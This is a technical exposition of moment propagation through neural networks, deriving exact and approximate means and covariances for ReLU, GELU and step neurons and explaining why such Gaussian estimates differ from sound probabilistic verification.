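# Propagating means and variances through neural networks: moment matching, its accuracy, and why it is not verification

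## What it means to pass a probability distribution through a network

Moment propagation is a family of methods for estimating how uncertain a neural network's output is when the network's input or weights are random. Moments are averages of powers of a random quantity. The mean is the first moment, and the variance can be computed from the first two. These methods use formulas to compute a few moments layer by layer, whereas the more obvious approach is to run the network on thousands of random inputs and look at the results.

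At the UK's National Physical Laboratory, Thompson and McCrory (2026), in *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons*, trained a network with 12 hidden units to estimate the state of health of a lithium-ion cell, a percentage that expresses how worn the cell is. The network takes two inputs, both derived from measurements of the cell's electrical impedance. Temperature fluctuations disturb those measurements, so a probability distribution describes the inputs better than two exact numbers do. The trained network is deterministic, so the same two numbers always give the same estimate, but noise in the inputs makes the estimate noisy too. An engineer might want to know the average estimate, its spread, or how often noise alone would push it below the level at which the workshop scraps a cell.

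### The task

A trained network $f$ maps a random input $X$ to an output $Y = f(X)$. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) states the general problem as characterising the distribution of $Y$ when $X$ is Gaussian with known mean and covariance. People who care about safety usually want only the violation probability, which is the probability that the output breaks a given requirement. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) writes the requirement as a finite list of linear inequalities, $Cy \ge a$, which can express statements such as "the first output stays above the second". Its test cases include the networks of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and a controller for a rocket lander.

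In principle, one could derive the density of $Y$ and integrate it over the forbidden region. Li and colleagues remark that the complexity of deep networks often rules this out, and Kuang and Lin note that evaluating the output distribution exactly is NP-hard, so no known method runs in manageable time on every network as networks grow. The usual fallback is Monte Carlo sampling, which draws random inputs, runs the network on each, and averages the results. Its error shrinks only with the square root of the number of draws. Thompson and McCrory measured this on a network small enough to have exact formulas for comparison. Over 40 test cells, the typical error in the sampled mean fell from 0.0022 with a thousand draws to 0.000068 with a million, so a thousand times as many draws made the error about 32 times smaller.

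### Means, covariances and layers

The mean $\mu$ of a random number is its average. The variance $\sigma^2$ is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. For two random numbers $X_i$ and $X_j$, the covariance is the average of $(X_i - \mu_i)(X_j - \mu_j)$. It is positive when the two tend to lie on the same side of their means and negative when they tend to lie on opposite sides. Dividing it by $\sigma_i \sigma_j$ gives the correlation $\rho_{ij}$, which lies between $-1$ and $1$. A list of $n$ random numbers has a mean vector $\mu$ with $n$ entries and an $n \times n$ covariance matrix $\Sigma$, whose diagonal holds the variances.

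A single random number is Gaussian if its density is the bell curve

$$\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\left(-\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

A random vector is Gaussian if every weighted sum of its entries is a Gaussian number, counting a constant as a Gaussian with variance zero. We write $X \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \Sigma)$ for a Gaussian vector with mean vector $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which together determine its distribution. For example, a Gaussian number with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma > 0$ falls below $a$ with probability $\Phi((a-\mu)/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. In general, many different distributions can share the same mean and covariance.

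A network layer does two things in turn. In the notation of Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, it first computes the pre-activations

$$y = Wx + b$$

from its input $x$, using a matrix of weights $W$ and a vector of offsets $b$, and then applies one fixed nonlinear function to each entry separately, $z_i = g(y_i)$. The vector $z$ is the input of the next layer. Three choices of $g$ matter here. The ReLU returns $y$ if $y$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The Heaviside step returns 1 if $y$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, returns $y\,\Phi(y)$.

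The scheme also covers convolutional and residual networks. A convolution, the standard operation in image networks, is a linear map, so it already has the form $Wx+b$. Residual networks add a linear copy of a layer's input to its output, and Kuang and Lin write such a layer as $g(Ax+b) + Cx + d$. The softmax, which turns final scores into probabilities, does not act entry by entry, so Wright and colleagues stop before it and report the moments of the scores.

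### The linear step is exact

Suppose the input $x$ has mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Averaging is linear, so the mean of $Wx + b$ is $W\mu + b$. Subtracting this mean from $y$ removes $b$ and leaves $W(x-\mu)$. The covariance of $y$ is therefore the average of $W(x-\mu)(x-\mu)^\top W^\top$, and since $W$ is constant it comes outside the average:

$$\mu_y = W\mu + b, \qquad \Sigma_y = W \Sigma W^\top.$$

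These two equations hold for any input distribution that has a covariance. If $x$ is Gaussian, then so is $y$, because any weighted sum of the entries of $y$ is a weighted sum of the entries of $x$ plus a constant, and every such sum is Gaussian by the definition above.

Take two sensor readings with means 2 and 1, variances of 1 each, and covariance 0.5. Let the first neuron compute $y_1 = x_1 - x_2 - 1$ and the second $y_2 = 2x_2$. Then

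$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W\Sigma W^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 4 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the means are 0 and 2. The readings had correlation $0.5$ and the pre-activations have correlation $-0.5$. If the network ended here, and the requirement were that $y_2$ stay at or above zero, the violation probability would be $\Phi((0-2)/2) = \Phi(-1)$, or about 16%, with no approximation anywhere. A chain of linear layers would be no harder, since each one hands a Gaussian to the next.

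### The first nonlinearity ends this

The network then applies a ReLU to $y_1$, which is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Half of the time $y_1$ is negative and the output is exactly 0. Otherwise the output equals $y_1$ and follows the right half of the bell curve. The output distribution has a spike at zero beside half a bell curve, so it is not Gaussian.

When a standard Gaussian passes through a ReLU, the output's mean and variance have closed forms and are about 0.40 and 0.34. Moment propagation replaces the output distribution with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance, then continues through the network. In this example, that Gaussian puts about 25% of its probability below zero, although a ReLU output is never negative.

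The next linear map takes the mean and covariance of $z$ and returns the correct mean and covariance of the next pre-activations, whether or not $z$ is Gaussian. The Gaussian assumption starts to cause error at the second nonlinearity, because the average of a ReLU depends on the whole shape of its input distribution, and after the first hidden layer that shape is only approximately Gaussian. Thompson and McCrory likewise describe the assumption of Gaussian pre-activations as true at the first hidden layer and an approximation at all later ones. How good the approximation is depends on the network. A pre-activation in a wide layer is a sum of many terms, and by the central limit theorem, sums of many weakly dependent terms tend towards a Gaussian. Wright and colleagues call this a loose justification, which seems about right.

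One can also linearise the network, replacing it with its tangent at the mean input. The tangent is a linear map, so a Gaussian input gives a Gaussian output. *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models* (2026) derives the output mean and covariance this way for networks whose input and parameters are both uncertain. The output mean is the network's value at the mean input and mean parameters. Linearisation takes little compute and works when the noise is small compared with the distance over which the network's slope changes. When the noise is larger, it can miss the effect of the noise entirely. A ReLU whose pre-activation has mean $-1$ and variance 1 is flat at the mean, so linearisation gives an output of exactly 0 with no uncertainty, although the neuron is active about 16% of the time.

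### Where the method comes from

The idea of doing one step exactly and then falling back to a Gaussian is older than its use in neural networks. Control engineers call it assumed density filtering (ADF), and it extends the Kalman filter, the standard method for tracking the state of a linear system from noisy observations. Minka (2013), in *Expectation Propagation for Approximate Bayesian Inference*, a 2001 conference paper that went online later, credits control (Maybeck in 1982), statistics (Lauritzen in 1992) and artificial intelligence (Boyen and Koller in 1998, Opper and Winther in 1999) with proposing it independently. In the original setting, the filter computes the exact updated distribution after each observation, replaces it with, say, a Gaussian of the same mean and variance, and moves to the next observation. Minka also points out that information discarded early may turn out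 to matter later, a weakness that carries over to networks, where layers take the place of observations.

The formulas for single neurons come from *Variational Learning in Nonlinear Gaussian Belief Networks* (Frey and Hinton, 1999). An appendix gives the exact output mean and variance of linear, step and rectified units with Gaussian input. For a smooth squashing unit, it gives the exact mean and an approximate upper bound on the variance. Frey and Hinton treat the mean and variance at each hidden unit as adjustable numbers and tune them to tighten a lower bound on the likelihood of the training data. They do not compute one layer's moments from those of the layer before, although Wright and colleagues list the paper among those that contain a version of the layer-by-layer algorithm.

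Speech recognition was an early application. Software that cleans up a noisy recording leaves some error behind, and it can often roughly estimate how much. *Propagation of uncertainty through multilayer perceptrons for robust automatic speech recognition* (Astudillo and Neto, 2011) developed ways to pass that uncertainty through a network. Bibi and colleagues (2018) later used the method to study how robust trained image networks are to noise, and Gast and Roth (2018) used ADF to train networks that output a variance along with each prediction. In *Deterministic Variational Inference for Robust Bayesian Neural Networks* (2018), Wu and colleagues applied moment propagation to networks whose weights are random. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) treats mean propagation and covariance propagation as the two simplest cases of a more general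 algorithm.

### Which quantity the reader needs

Someone who wants good predictions from noisy inputs needs the mean of the output and perhaps its variance. In speech recognition, for example, the recogniser needs only an average score for each candidate sound. *Uncertainty Propagation through Deep Neural Networks* (Abdelaziz, Watanabe and colleagues, 2015) compares several ways of computing that average in a network with seven hidden layers of 2,048 units. Ignoring the uncertainty gave a word error rate of 21.67% on the test set. Averaging over 50 random samples of the input lowered it to 21.27%, while a layer-by-layer formula that treated the neurons as independent and approximated their nonlinearity raised it to 23.82%. The formula's loss was several times larger than the small gain from sampling, which suggests that a crude estimate of the mean can do more harm than no correction.

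A network with random weights, usually called Bayesian, learns a distribution over each weight instead of a single value. Its training objective includes an average, over all the random weights, of how well the network fits the data. Wright and colleagues point out that this average has no exact formula for modern networks, so it is usually estimated by sampling weights. Propagated moments can replace the samples. Training then requires the mean and covariance of the final layer for each training example, in a differentiable form so that gradient descent can be used. The linear step also changes, because $Wx$ is now a product of random quantities.

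Judging a safety claim is the most demanding of these jobs because it requires the violation probability, which a mean and a variance do not determine unless the output is Gaussian. It also matters whether the claim gives an estimate, a statistical confidence bound or a sound bound. An estimate is meant to be close to the violation probability, but has no guarantee about the size or direction of its error. A statistical confidence bound is computed from random samples by a procedure whose result is too low in at most a stated fraction of runs, such as 1%. A sound bound is proved to be no smaller than the true violation probability of the particular network being checked.

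If the network runs quickly, it is easy to bound the probability of a violation by sampling. If violations have probability $p$ or more, then $n$ independent draws all miss them with probability at most $(1-p)^n$. So to claim with confidence $\psi$ that the violation probability is below $p$, one needs $n \ge \ln(1-\psi)/\ln(1-p)$ draws without a violation. For 99% confidence that the violation probability is below one in a thousand, 4,603 such draws are enough, and for one in a million, about 4.6 million are. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses the same formula to decide how many inputs to sample when it estimates the range of each neuron.

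A sound bound requires a proof about the network. Li and colleagues divide the input space into boxes and prove, box by box, that the outputs are all safe or all unsafe, which gives an interval that must contain the true probability. Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, call a verifier sound if, whenever it declares that the requirement holds with at least the desired probability, it does. Moment propagation on its own gives an estimate, because each time it replaces a distribution with a Gaussian, it introduces an error that it does not track.

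## One layer: exact means, variances and covariances

If the input is Gaussian, the mean and covariance of the first hidden layer's output can be computed exactly by integrating against the Gaussian density. The integrals take a few lines for one neuron but are harder for a pair, and most authors who applied the pairwise integrals to neural networks used special cases or approximations until two papers in 2026 gave closed forms.

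Below, $y$ is a pre-activation with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma > 0$, and $z = g(y)$ is the neuron's output. The ratio $\alpha = \mu/\sigma$ is the number of standard deviations the mean lies above zero, and $\varphi$ is the standard Gaussian density.

### One neuron

Write $y = \mu + \sigma u$, where $u$ is a standard Gaussian. The ReLU returns $y$ when $u > -\alpha$ and 0 otherwise, so its average is

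$$E[z] = \int_{-\alpha}^{\infty} (\mu + \sigma u)\,\varphi(u)\,du = \mu\,\Phi(\alpha) + \sigma\,\varphi(\alpha).$$

The first term is $\mu$ times the probability that $u$ exceeds $-\alpha$, which is $\Phi(\alpha)$ by symmetry. The second term follows because the derivative of $\varphi(u)$ is $-u\varphi(u)$, so the integral of $u\varphi(u)$ from $-\alpha$ to $\infty$ is $\varphi(-\alpha) = \varphi(\alpha)$.

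The second moment works the same way:

$$E[z^2] = \int_{-\alpha}^{\infty} (\mu^2 + 2\mu\sigma u + \sigma^2 u^2)\,\varphi(u)\,du = (\mu^2+\sigma^2)\,\Phi(\alpha) + \mu\sigma\,\varphi(\alpha).$$

The only new integral is that of $u^2\varphi(u)$, which equals $\Phi(\alpha) - \alpha\varphi(\alpha)$ by integration by parts. Because $\sigma^2\alpha = \mu\sigma$, the second term, once multiplied by $\sigma^2$, cancels half of the cross term $2\mu\sigma\varphi(\alpha)$. The variance is $E[z^2] - E[z]^2$.

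For an input with mean 0 and variance 1, the formulas give an output mean of 0.399 and a variance of $0.5 - 0.159 = 0.341$. For an input with mean $-1$ and variance 1, they give an output mean of 0.083 and a standard deviation of 0.26, whereas linearisation gives a constant output of 0.

The Heaviside step outputs 1 with probability $\Phi(\alpha)$ and 0 otherwise, so the output has mean $\Phi(\alpha)$ and variance $\Phi(\alpha)(1-\Phi(\alpha))$.

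The GELU, $y\,\Phi(y)$, needs a trick because $\Phi$ now sits inside the integral. Kuang and Lin read $\Phi(y)$ as the probability that an independent standard Gaussian $u$ falls below $y$. The average of $\Phi(y)$ is then the probability that $u - y$ falls below 0. Since $u-y$ is Gaussian with mean $-\mu$ and variance $1+\sigma^2$, that probability is $\Phi(\mu/s)$ with $s = \sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$. To deal with the remaining factor $y$, they use Stein's identity, which says that $E[(y-\mu)f(y)] = \sigma^2 E[f'(y)]$ for a Gaussian $y$ and a smooth function $f$. Taking $f = \Phi$ gives

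$$E[z] = \mu\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{s}\right) + \frac{\sigma^2}{s}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{s}\right).$$

Wright and colleagues derived this mean in 2024 by Fourier analysis. The variance also has a closed form if one accepts the cumulative distribution function of a Gaussian pair as part of one, although Wright and colleagues remarked that it did not appear to. The variance follows from applying Kuang and Lin's covariance formula for two GELU neurons to a neuron and itself. For a standard Gaussian input, the GELU's mean is 0.282 and its variance is 0.346.

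The sine has the mean $e^{-\sigma^2/2}\sin\mu$, but the logistic sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-y})$ has no known closed-form mean. Wright and colleagues approximate it by evaluating the sigmoid at $\mu/\sqrt{1+0.368\,\sigma^2}$, a formula Daunizeau published in 2017. The constant 0.368 comes from a numerical fit, and they found that its best value depends on the range of means and variances of interest.

### Why pairs of neurons are the hard part

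The next linear map mixes the neurons of a layer, and the variance of a mixture depends on their covariance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2) = w_1^2\,\mathrm{Var}(z_1) + w_2^2\,\mathrm{Var}(z_2) + 2 w_1 w_2\,\mathrm{Cov}(z_1, z_2).$$

A network with two hidden neurons shows how much the last term can matter. Let $x \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$, $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Each neuron has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. For any $x$, at most one is positive, so the product $h_1h_2$ is always 0, and the covariance is $0 - 0.399^2 = -0.159$.

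If the output neuron adds $h_1$ and $h_2$, the result is $|x|$, which has variance $0.682 - 0.318 \approx 0.363$. If it subtracts them, the result is $h_1 - h_2 = x$, which has variance $0.682 + 0.318 = 1$. Treating the two neurons as independent gives 0.682 in both cases, which is almost twice the true variance of the sum and about two thirds of that of the difference. The independence assumption can't be relied on to be cautious, because the output weights determine whether it overestimates or underestimates the variance.

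The error carries over to probabilities. If the difference is required to stay above $-2$, the true violation probability is $\Phi(-2)$, or 2.3%, but a Gaussian with variance 0.682 gives 0.8%. In a more extreme example from Kuang and Lin, a layer of $m$ neurons all copy the same standard Gaussian input, and an output neuron averages them. The output equals the input, so its variance is 1, but the independence assumption gives $1/m$.

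So a careful method needs $E[z_i z_j]$ for every pair in the layer, and this is an integral over a plane:

$$E[z_i z_j] = \iint g(y_i)\,g(y_j)\,p(y_i, y_j)\,dy_i\,dy_j,$$

where $p$ is the joint density of the two pre-activations. For Heaviside neurons, it is the probability that both pre-activations are positive, which is the mass that a tilted two-dimensional bell puts on one quadrant. That mass has no elementary formula in general. The integral depends on five numbers (two means, two variances and a covariance), and Kuang and Lin point out that a table over five dimensions is impractical. A layer of 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs, so whatever replaces the integral must also be cheap.

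### Zero means

The integral becomes easy when both means are 0. Let $\rho$ be the correlation of the two pre-activations, and let $\theta$ be the angle with $\cos\theta = \rho$. Any such pair has the form

$$y_i = \sigma_i R\cos t, \qquad y_j = \sigma_j R\cos(t - \theta),$$

where $t$ is a uniformly random angle and $R$ is the distance from the origin of a standard Gaussian point in the plane, independent of $t$. Scaling its input by a positive number scales a ReLU's output by the same number, so $R$ comes out of both neurons as a factor $R^2$, whose average is 2. What remains is an integral over angles. Both neurons are active on an arc of length $\pi - \theta$, and integrating $\cos t\cos(t-\theta)$ over it gives

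$$E[z_iz_j] = \frac{\sigma_i\sigma_j}{2\pi}\left[\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\right].$$

Cho and Saul used this formula in 2009 in work on kernel methods, and Bibi and colleagues based their 2018 analysis of image networks on the zero-mean case. *Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same split into distance and angle for every Gaussian average in its ReLU calculations and computes the integrals over angles numerically.

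The formula is exact under its assumption, and it handles the two-neuron example correctly, since there $\rho = -1$, so $\theta = \pi$ and the bracket is 0. But real pre-activations rarely have mean 0, because the layer has offsets $b$ and the ReLU outputs of the previous layer have positive means. When the means are not 0, the Gaussian density is no longer centered at the corner of the quadrant, and the integral over the radius no longer factors out.

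The resulting error can be large. For two pre-activations with variance 1 and correlation 0.5, the formula gives an output covariance of 0.145, but the true covariance is 0.363 if both means are 1 instead of 0.

### An asymptote and a Gaussian correction

*Deterministic Variational Inference for Robust Bayesian Neural Networks*, whose method (DVI) trains networks with random weights, starts from the opposite extreme. If neuron $j$ has a mean far above zero, it is practically always active, and its output is just $y_j$. The covariance of $y_j$ with any smooth function of $y_i$ follows from Stein's identity for a pair:

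$$\mathrm{Cov}(f(y_i), y_j) = \mathrm{Cov}(y_i, y_j)\,E[f'(y_i)].$$

The slope of a ReLU is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 otherwise, so its average slope is $\Phi(\alpha_i)$. If neuron $j$ has a mean far below zero, it is practically never active, and the covariance vanishes. One expression fits all of these limits:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(z_i, z_j) \approx \rho\,\sigma_i\sigma_j\,\Phi(\alpha_i)\,\Phi(\alpha_j).$$

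Each neuron passes on its fluctuations in proportion to how often it is active. For the Heaviside step, the corresponding limit of the covariance is 0.

The expression is least accurate when both means are near 0. DVI therefore adds a Gaussian correction in $\alpha_i$ and $\alpha_j$, with its height and curvature chosen to match the exact value and its second derivatives at zero means. The remaining error is at intermediate means, where the true gap is not exactly Gaussian.

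Anyone who codes this from the published table should check the ReLU constant. With $\bar\rho = \sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, the table gives a height of $\left(\arcsin\rho + \rho/(1+\bar\rho)\right)/2\pi$, or 0.126 at $\rho = 0.5$. Subtracting the asymptote from the zero-mean formula gives

$$\frac{\rho}{2\pi}\left(\arcsin\rho - \frac{\rho}{1+\bar\rho}\right),$$

which is 0.020. The table's remaining ReLU coefficients fit the exact second derivatives once the plus becomes a minus and the factor $\rho$ is restored, so the constant looks like a misprint.

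That would change how to read a comparison by Wright and colleagues. They fixed variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, varied both means from $-5$ to 5, and reported a largest error of 0.116 for the DVI formula. The asymptote alone, without the bump that corrects it, has a largest error of 0.020. DVI's inventors are unlikely to have derived a correction that makes the error nearly six times larger. With the constant repaired, the formula is off by about 0.0001 when the means are 1 and $-1$, and by less when both are 1. DVI's approximation for a single pair is therefore probably much more accurate than the comparison suggests.

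### A power series in the correlation

Wright and colleagues found a formula that covers any nonlinearity whose mean is a smooth function of $\mu$. Averaging $g(y)$ over a Gaussian amounts to sliding a bell curve along $g$, which is a convolution in $\mu$, and a Fourier transform turns convolutions into products. In the transformed problem, two independent neurons contribute one factor each. Correlation adds a single further factor, the exponential of $-4\pi^2\rho\,\sigma_i\sigma_j\xi_i\xi_j$, where $\xi_i$ and $\xi_j$ are frequencies. Expanding this exponential in powers of $\rho$ produces terms in $\xi_i^k\xi_j^k$, and multiplying by $\xi^k$ corresponds to differentiating $k$ times with respect to the mean. The result is

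$$\mathrm{Cov}(z_i,z_j) = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{\rho^k}{k!}\left(\sigma_i^k\frac{\partial^k E[z_i]}{\partial\mu_i^k}\right)\left(\sigma_j^k\frac{\partial^k E[z_j]}{\partial\mu_j^k}\right).$$

Each bracket depends on only one neuron, so a program can compute a short list of numbers per neuron and then combine them for all pairs. For a layer of $n$ neurons, this takes a number of operations proportional to $n^2$ per term.

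For the ReLU the first bracket is $\sigma\Phi(\alpha)$, so the first term equals the DVI asymptote. The second, third and fourth brackets are $\sigma\varphi(\alpha)$, $-\sigma\alpha\varphi(\alpha)$ and $\sigma(\alpha^2-1)\varphi(\alpha)$. For the pair with means of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the first term is 0.3539 and the first four sum to 0.3625, which matches the exact covariance to four decimal places. Wright and colleagues measured a largest error of 0.00037 with four terms over their whole grid of means.

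Errors this small can still matter because a layer has many pairs. Suppose 100 neurons have pre-activations with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.5 between every pair, and the next neuron adds their outputs with weights of 0.1. The exact variance of the sum is 14.7, while assuming the neurons are independent gives 0.34. Using only the first term of the series gives 12.7, about 14% too low, although the error in each covariance is only 0.02. Using four terms reduces the error in the variance to about 0.004.

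The full series is exact, so the only error comes from dropping terms, and the terms shrink slowly when the correlation is close to 1 or $-1$. In the two-neuron example, the correlation is $-1$ and the exact covariance is $-0.159$. One term gives $-0.250$, two give $-0.170$ and four give $-0.164$.

Wright and colleagues give a general expression for the $k$-th coefficient for the Heaviside step, the ReLU and the GELU. It uses Hermite polynomials, a standard family that a short recursion generates. Kuang and Lin, and Thompson and McCrory, object that someone has to work out each coefficient by hand for each nonlinearity, which is a fair complaint about new nonlinearities but not about these three. Slow convergence at strong correlations is the more serious limitation.

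### Closed forms

Both 2026 papers arrive at the same formula for the ReLU with arbitrary means, variances and correlation. In Thompson and McCrory's notation, for $|\rho| < 1$,

$$\begin{aligned}E[z_iz_j] ={}& \mu_j\sigma_i\,\varphi(\alpha_i)\,\Phi(\omega_{ji}) + \mu_i\sigma_j\,\varphi(\alpha_j)\,\Phi(\omega_{ij})\\ &+ \sigma_i\sigma_j(1-\rho^2)\,\varphi_2(\alpha_i,\alpha_j;\rho) + (\mu_i\mu_j + \rho\sigma_i\sigma_j)\,\Phi_2(\alpha_i,\alpha_j;\rho),\end{aligned}$$

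with $\omega_{ij} = (\alpha_i - \rho\alpha_j)/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. Here $\varphi_2$ and $\Phi_2$ are the density and cumulative distribution function of two standard Gaussians with correlation $\rho$. The factor $\Phi_2(\alpha_i,\alpha_j;\rho)$ is the probability that both neurons are active, and $\mu_i\mu_j + \rho\sigma_i\sigma_j$ is what the average product would be if they always were. The other three terms account for the fact that, when both neurons are active, their pre-activations tend to be larger than usual. Subtracting $E[z_i]E[z_j]$ gives the covariance, and setting both means to 0 recovers the zero-mean formula.

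The two derivations have little in common. Thompson and McCrory take a known formula for the average product of a Gaussian pair, given that both numbers are positive, and multiply it by the probability that both are. Kuang and Lin solve the harder GELU case by applying Stein's identity repeatedly, then use the fact that $\mathrm{GELU}(\lambda y)/\lambda$ approaches $\mathrm{ReLU}(y)$ as $\lambda$ grows. The agreement between the derivations is good evidence that the formula is right. It may be older than both papers. Kuang and Lin cite a 1990 article by Muthén, in a journal of mathematical and statistical psychology, for another way to derive the ReLU moments. Statisticians in that field call the same object a censored bivariate normal.

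Thompson and McCrory's comparison with sampling on the battery network also supports the formula. On logarithmic axes, the errors of the sampled mean and variance fell along lines with slopes of $-0.504$ and $-0.497$, close to the $-0.5$ expected from sampling error alone. If the formula were biased, the lines would have flattened out.

"Closed form" needs a small caveat, because $\Phi_2$ is itself an integral. Kuang and Lin warn that many software packages compute it by a kind of random sampling, which is too slow for every pair in a layer. Their remedy uses the fact that the derivative of $\Phi_2$ with respect to $\rho$ is $\varphi_2$. Integrating from 0 to $\rho$ and substituting $\sin t$ for the correlation leaves a one-dimensional integral over a finite range:

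$$\Phi_2(a,b;\rho) - \Phi(a)\Phi(b) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\int_0^{\arcsin\rho}\exp\left(-\frac{a^2+b^2-2ab\sin t}{2\cos^2 t}\right)dt.$$

A weighted sum of ten values of the integrand approximates the integral. For two Heaviside neurons, the left side of the equation with $a = \alpha_i$ and $b = \alpha_j$ is already the covariance. The remaining error comes from this ten-point rule and from rounding.

The ReLU formula divides by $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, so it breaks down at correlations of exactly 1 or $-1$, as in the two-neuron example. Thompson and McCrory treat this case separately. There, each pre-activation is a linear function of the other, so the integral over the plane reduces to one along a line. They also cover variances of 0, where the neuron's output is constant. A program needs these branches because layers often contain duplicate or opposite neurons.

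The table compares the methods on two pairs of ReLU neurons whose pre-activations have variance 1.

| Method | What it assumes beyond Gaussian pre-activations | Covariance: means 1 and 1, $\rho = 0.5$ | Covariance: means 0 and 0, $\rho = -1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent neurons | all covariances are 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero-mean formula | both means are 0 | 0.1453 | −0.1592 |
| DVI asymptote alone | a mean lies far from 0 | 0.3539 | −0.2500 |
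| DVI with the repaired correction | the remaining gap is a Gaussian bump | 0.3625 | −0.1592 |
| Power series, four terms | later terms are negligible | 0.3625 | −0.1638 |
| Closed form | nothing | 0.3625 | −0.1592 |

For a network with one hidden layer, a Gaussian input and a linear output, the closed form therefore gives the output's exact mean and variance. It does not give the output's distribution. For example, if $x$ is a zero-mean Gaussian, a Gaussian with the same mean and variance as $|x|$ puts 9% of its probability below zero, although $|x|$ is never negative.

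### Residual layers

The output of a residual layer is $z + v$, where $z = g(y)$ with $y = Ax + b$, and $v = Cx + d$ is the linear bypass. Since $y$ and $v$ come from the same $x$, they are correlated, and the covariance of the output has four parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(z_i+v_i,\,z_j+v_j) = \mathrm{Cov}(z_i,z_j) + \mathrm{Cov}(z_i,v_j) + \mathrm{Cov}(v_i,z_j) + \mathrm{Cov}(v_i,v_j).$$

The first part is the problem just solved, and the last is the linear rule $C\Sigma C^\top$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of $x$. The two in the middle, the cross-covariances between activation and bypass, look new but are easier than the first. Stein's identity for a pair reduces them to the average slope of a single neuron:

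$$\mathrm{Cov}(z_i, v_j) = (A\Sigma C^\top)_{ij}\times E[g'(y_i)].$$

The average slope is $\Phi(\alpha_i)$ for the ReLU and $\varphi(\alpha_i)/\sigma_i$ for the Heaviside step. For the GELU it is $\Phi(\mu_i/s_i) + (\mu_i/s_i^3)\,\varphi(\mu_i/s_i)$, where $s_i = \sqrt{1+\sigma_i^2}$.

A program that leaves out the cross terms can get the variance wrong even for one neuron. If $x \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$, then $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ has variance $1 + 0.341 + 2 \times 0.5 = 2.341$, while $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \min(x, 0)$ has variance $1 + 0.341 - 2 \times 0.5 = 0.341$. Without the cross terms, the program would compute 1.341 for both.

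Kuang and Lin describe their treatment of residual networks as the first exact one. This is true for the whole covariance matrix, but an appendix to *Deterministic Variational Inference for Robust Bayesian Neural Networks* already gives the same exact cross terms for the ReLU. That paper approximates only the covariances between activations. For the Heaviside step, the appendix divides by the variance instead of the standard deviation, so its formula is correct only when the variance is 1.

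Many residual networks add a copy of the input back after several layers instead of one. Kuang and Lin handle this by carrying the original input along as extra entries of each hidden layer, so that its covariance with the activations is available when the network adds it back. If the input has as many entries as the hidden layer, this quadruples the number of entries in the covariance matrix.

The leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small slope $c$ instead of setting them to 0, is a residual layer because it equals $(1-c)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(y) + c\,y$. The maximum of two numbers also has this form, since $\max(a,b) = b + \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$. Wright and colleagues cite work by Shriver that rewrites the pooling steps of image networks as sequences of linear and ReLU operations. Pooling over more than two numbers takes several such steps in a row, and from the second step on the inputs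 are no longer Gaussian.

### Softmax and attention

The softmax of $n$ scores has outputs $e^{a_i}/\sum_j e^{a_j}$. Each output depends on every score, so its mean is an $n$-dimensional integral, and methods for pairs of variables do not apply. The problem is unsolved even for two classes, because the softmax is then the logistic sigmoid of $a_1 - a_2$. Attention, which transformer language models use to combine information from different positions in a text, multiplies the result of a softmax by other random quantities. Kuang and Lin write that exact moments for softmax and attention appear to remain an open problem. Their paper cites work from as late as June 2026, so this assessment is recent.

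Training classifiers with DVI requires the average of $\log\sum_j e^{a_j}$, which DVI estimates by expanding the function to second order around the mean scores. The expansion works when the scores vary little, but for two independent scores with mean 0 and variance 16, it gives 4.7, while the true average is about 2.4. The DVI paper reports that, in preliminary experiments, either this expansion or a small number of random samples at the last step gave good results. Sampling there takes little compute because only the final scores are drawn, without running the network again for each draw. The same shortcut is not available for attention, because attention sits in the middle of the network and the next layer needs a mean and a covariance.

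## Many layers: replacing each layer's output by a Gaussian

Assumed density filtering extends the one-layer formulas to a deep network by repeating them, with a Gaussian put in place of each layer's output.

### The loop

Start with the mean vector $m$ and covariance matrix $S$ of the input. For each hidden layer:

1. Apply the linear rule to get the mean and covariance of the pre-activations, $\mu = Wm + b$ and $\Sigma = WSW^\top$.
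2. Treat the pre-activations as Gaussian with this $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, and use the closed forms to compute the mean of every neuron's output and the covariance of every pair.
3. Take these as the new $m$ and $S$, and discard everything else about the distribution of the outputs.

After the last linear map, report $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ for the network's scores.

If the input is Gaussian, step 2 is exact at the first hidden layer. Step 3 involves no arithmetic, but it causes all of the error apart from rounding, because it discards information about the distribution's shape and the next round of step 2 assumes that shape is Gaussian. In a residual layer, step 2 also adds the cross-covariances with the bypass.

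Control engineers repeat the same procedure over time. *Assumed Density Filtering and Smoothing with Neural Network Surrogate Models* (Kuang and Lin, 2025) uses a network to predict a physical system's next state from its current one. At each time step, the filter passes the Gaussian through the whole network once, then corrects it with a new measurement.

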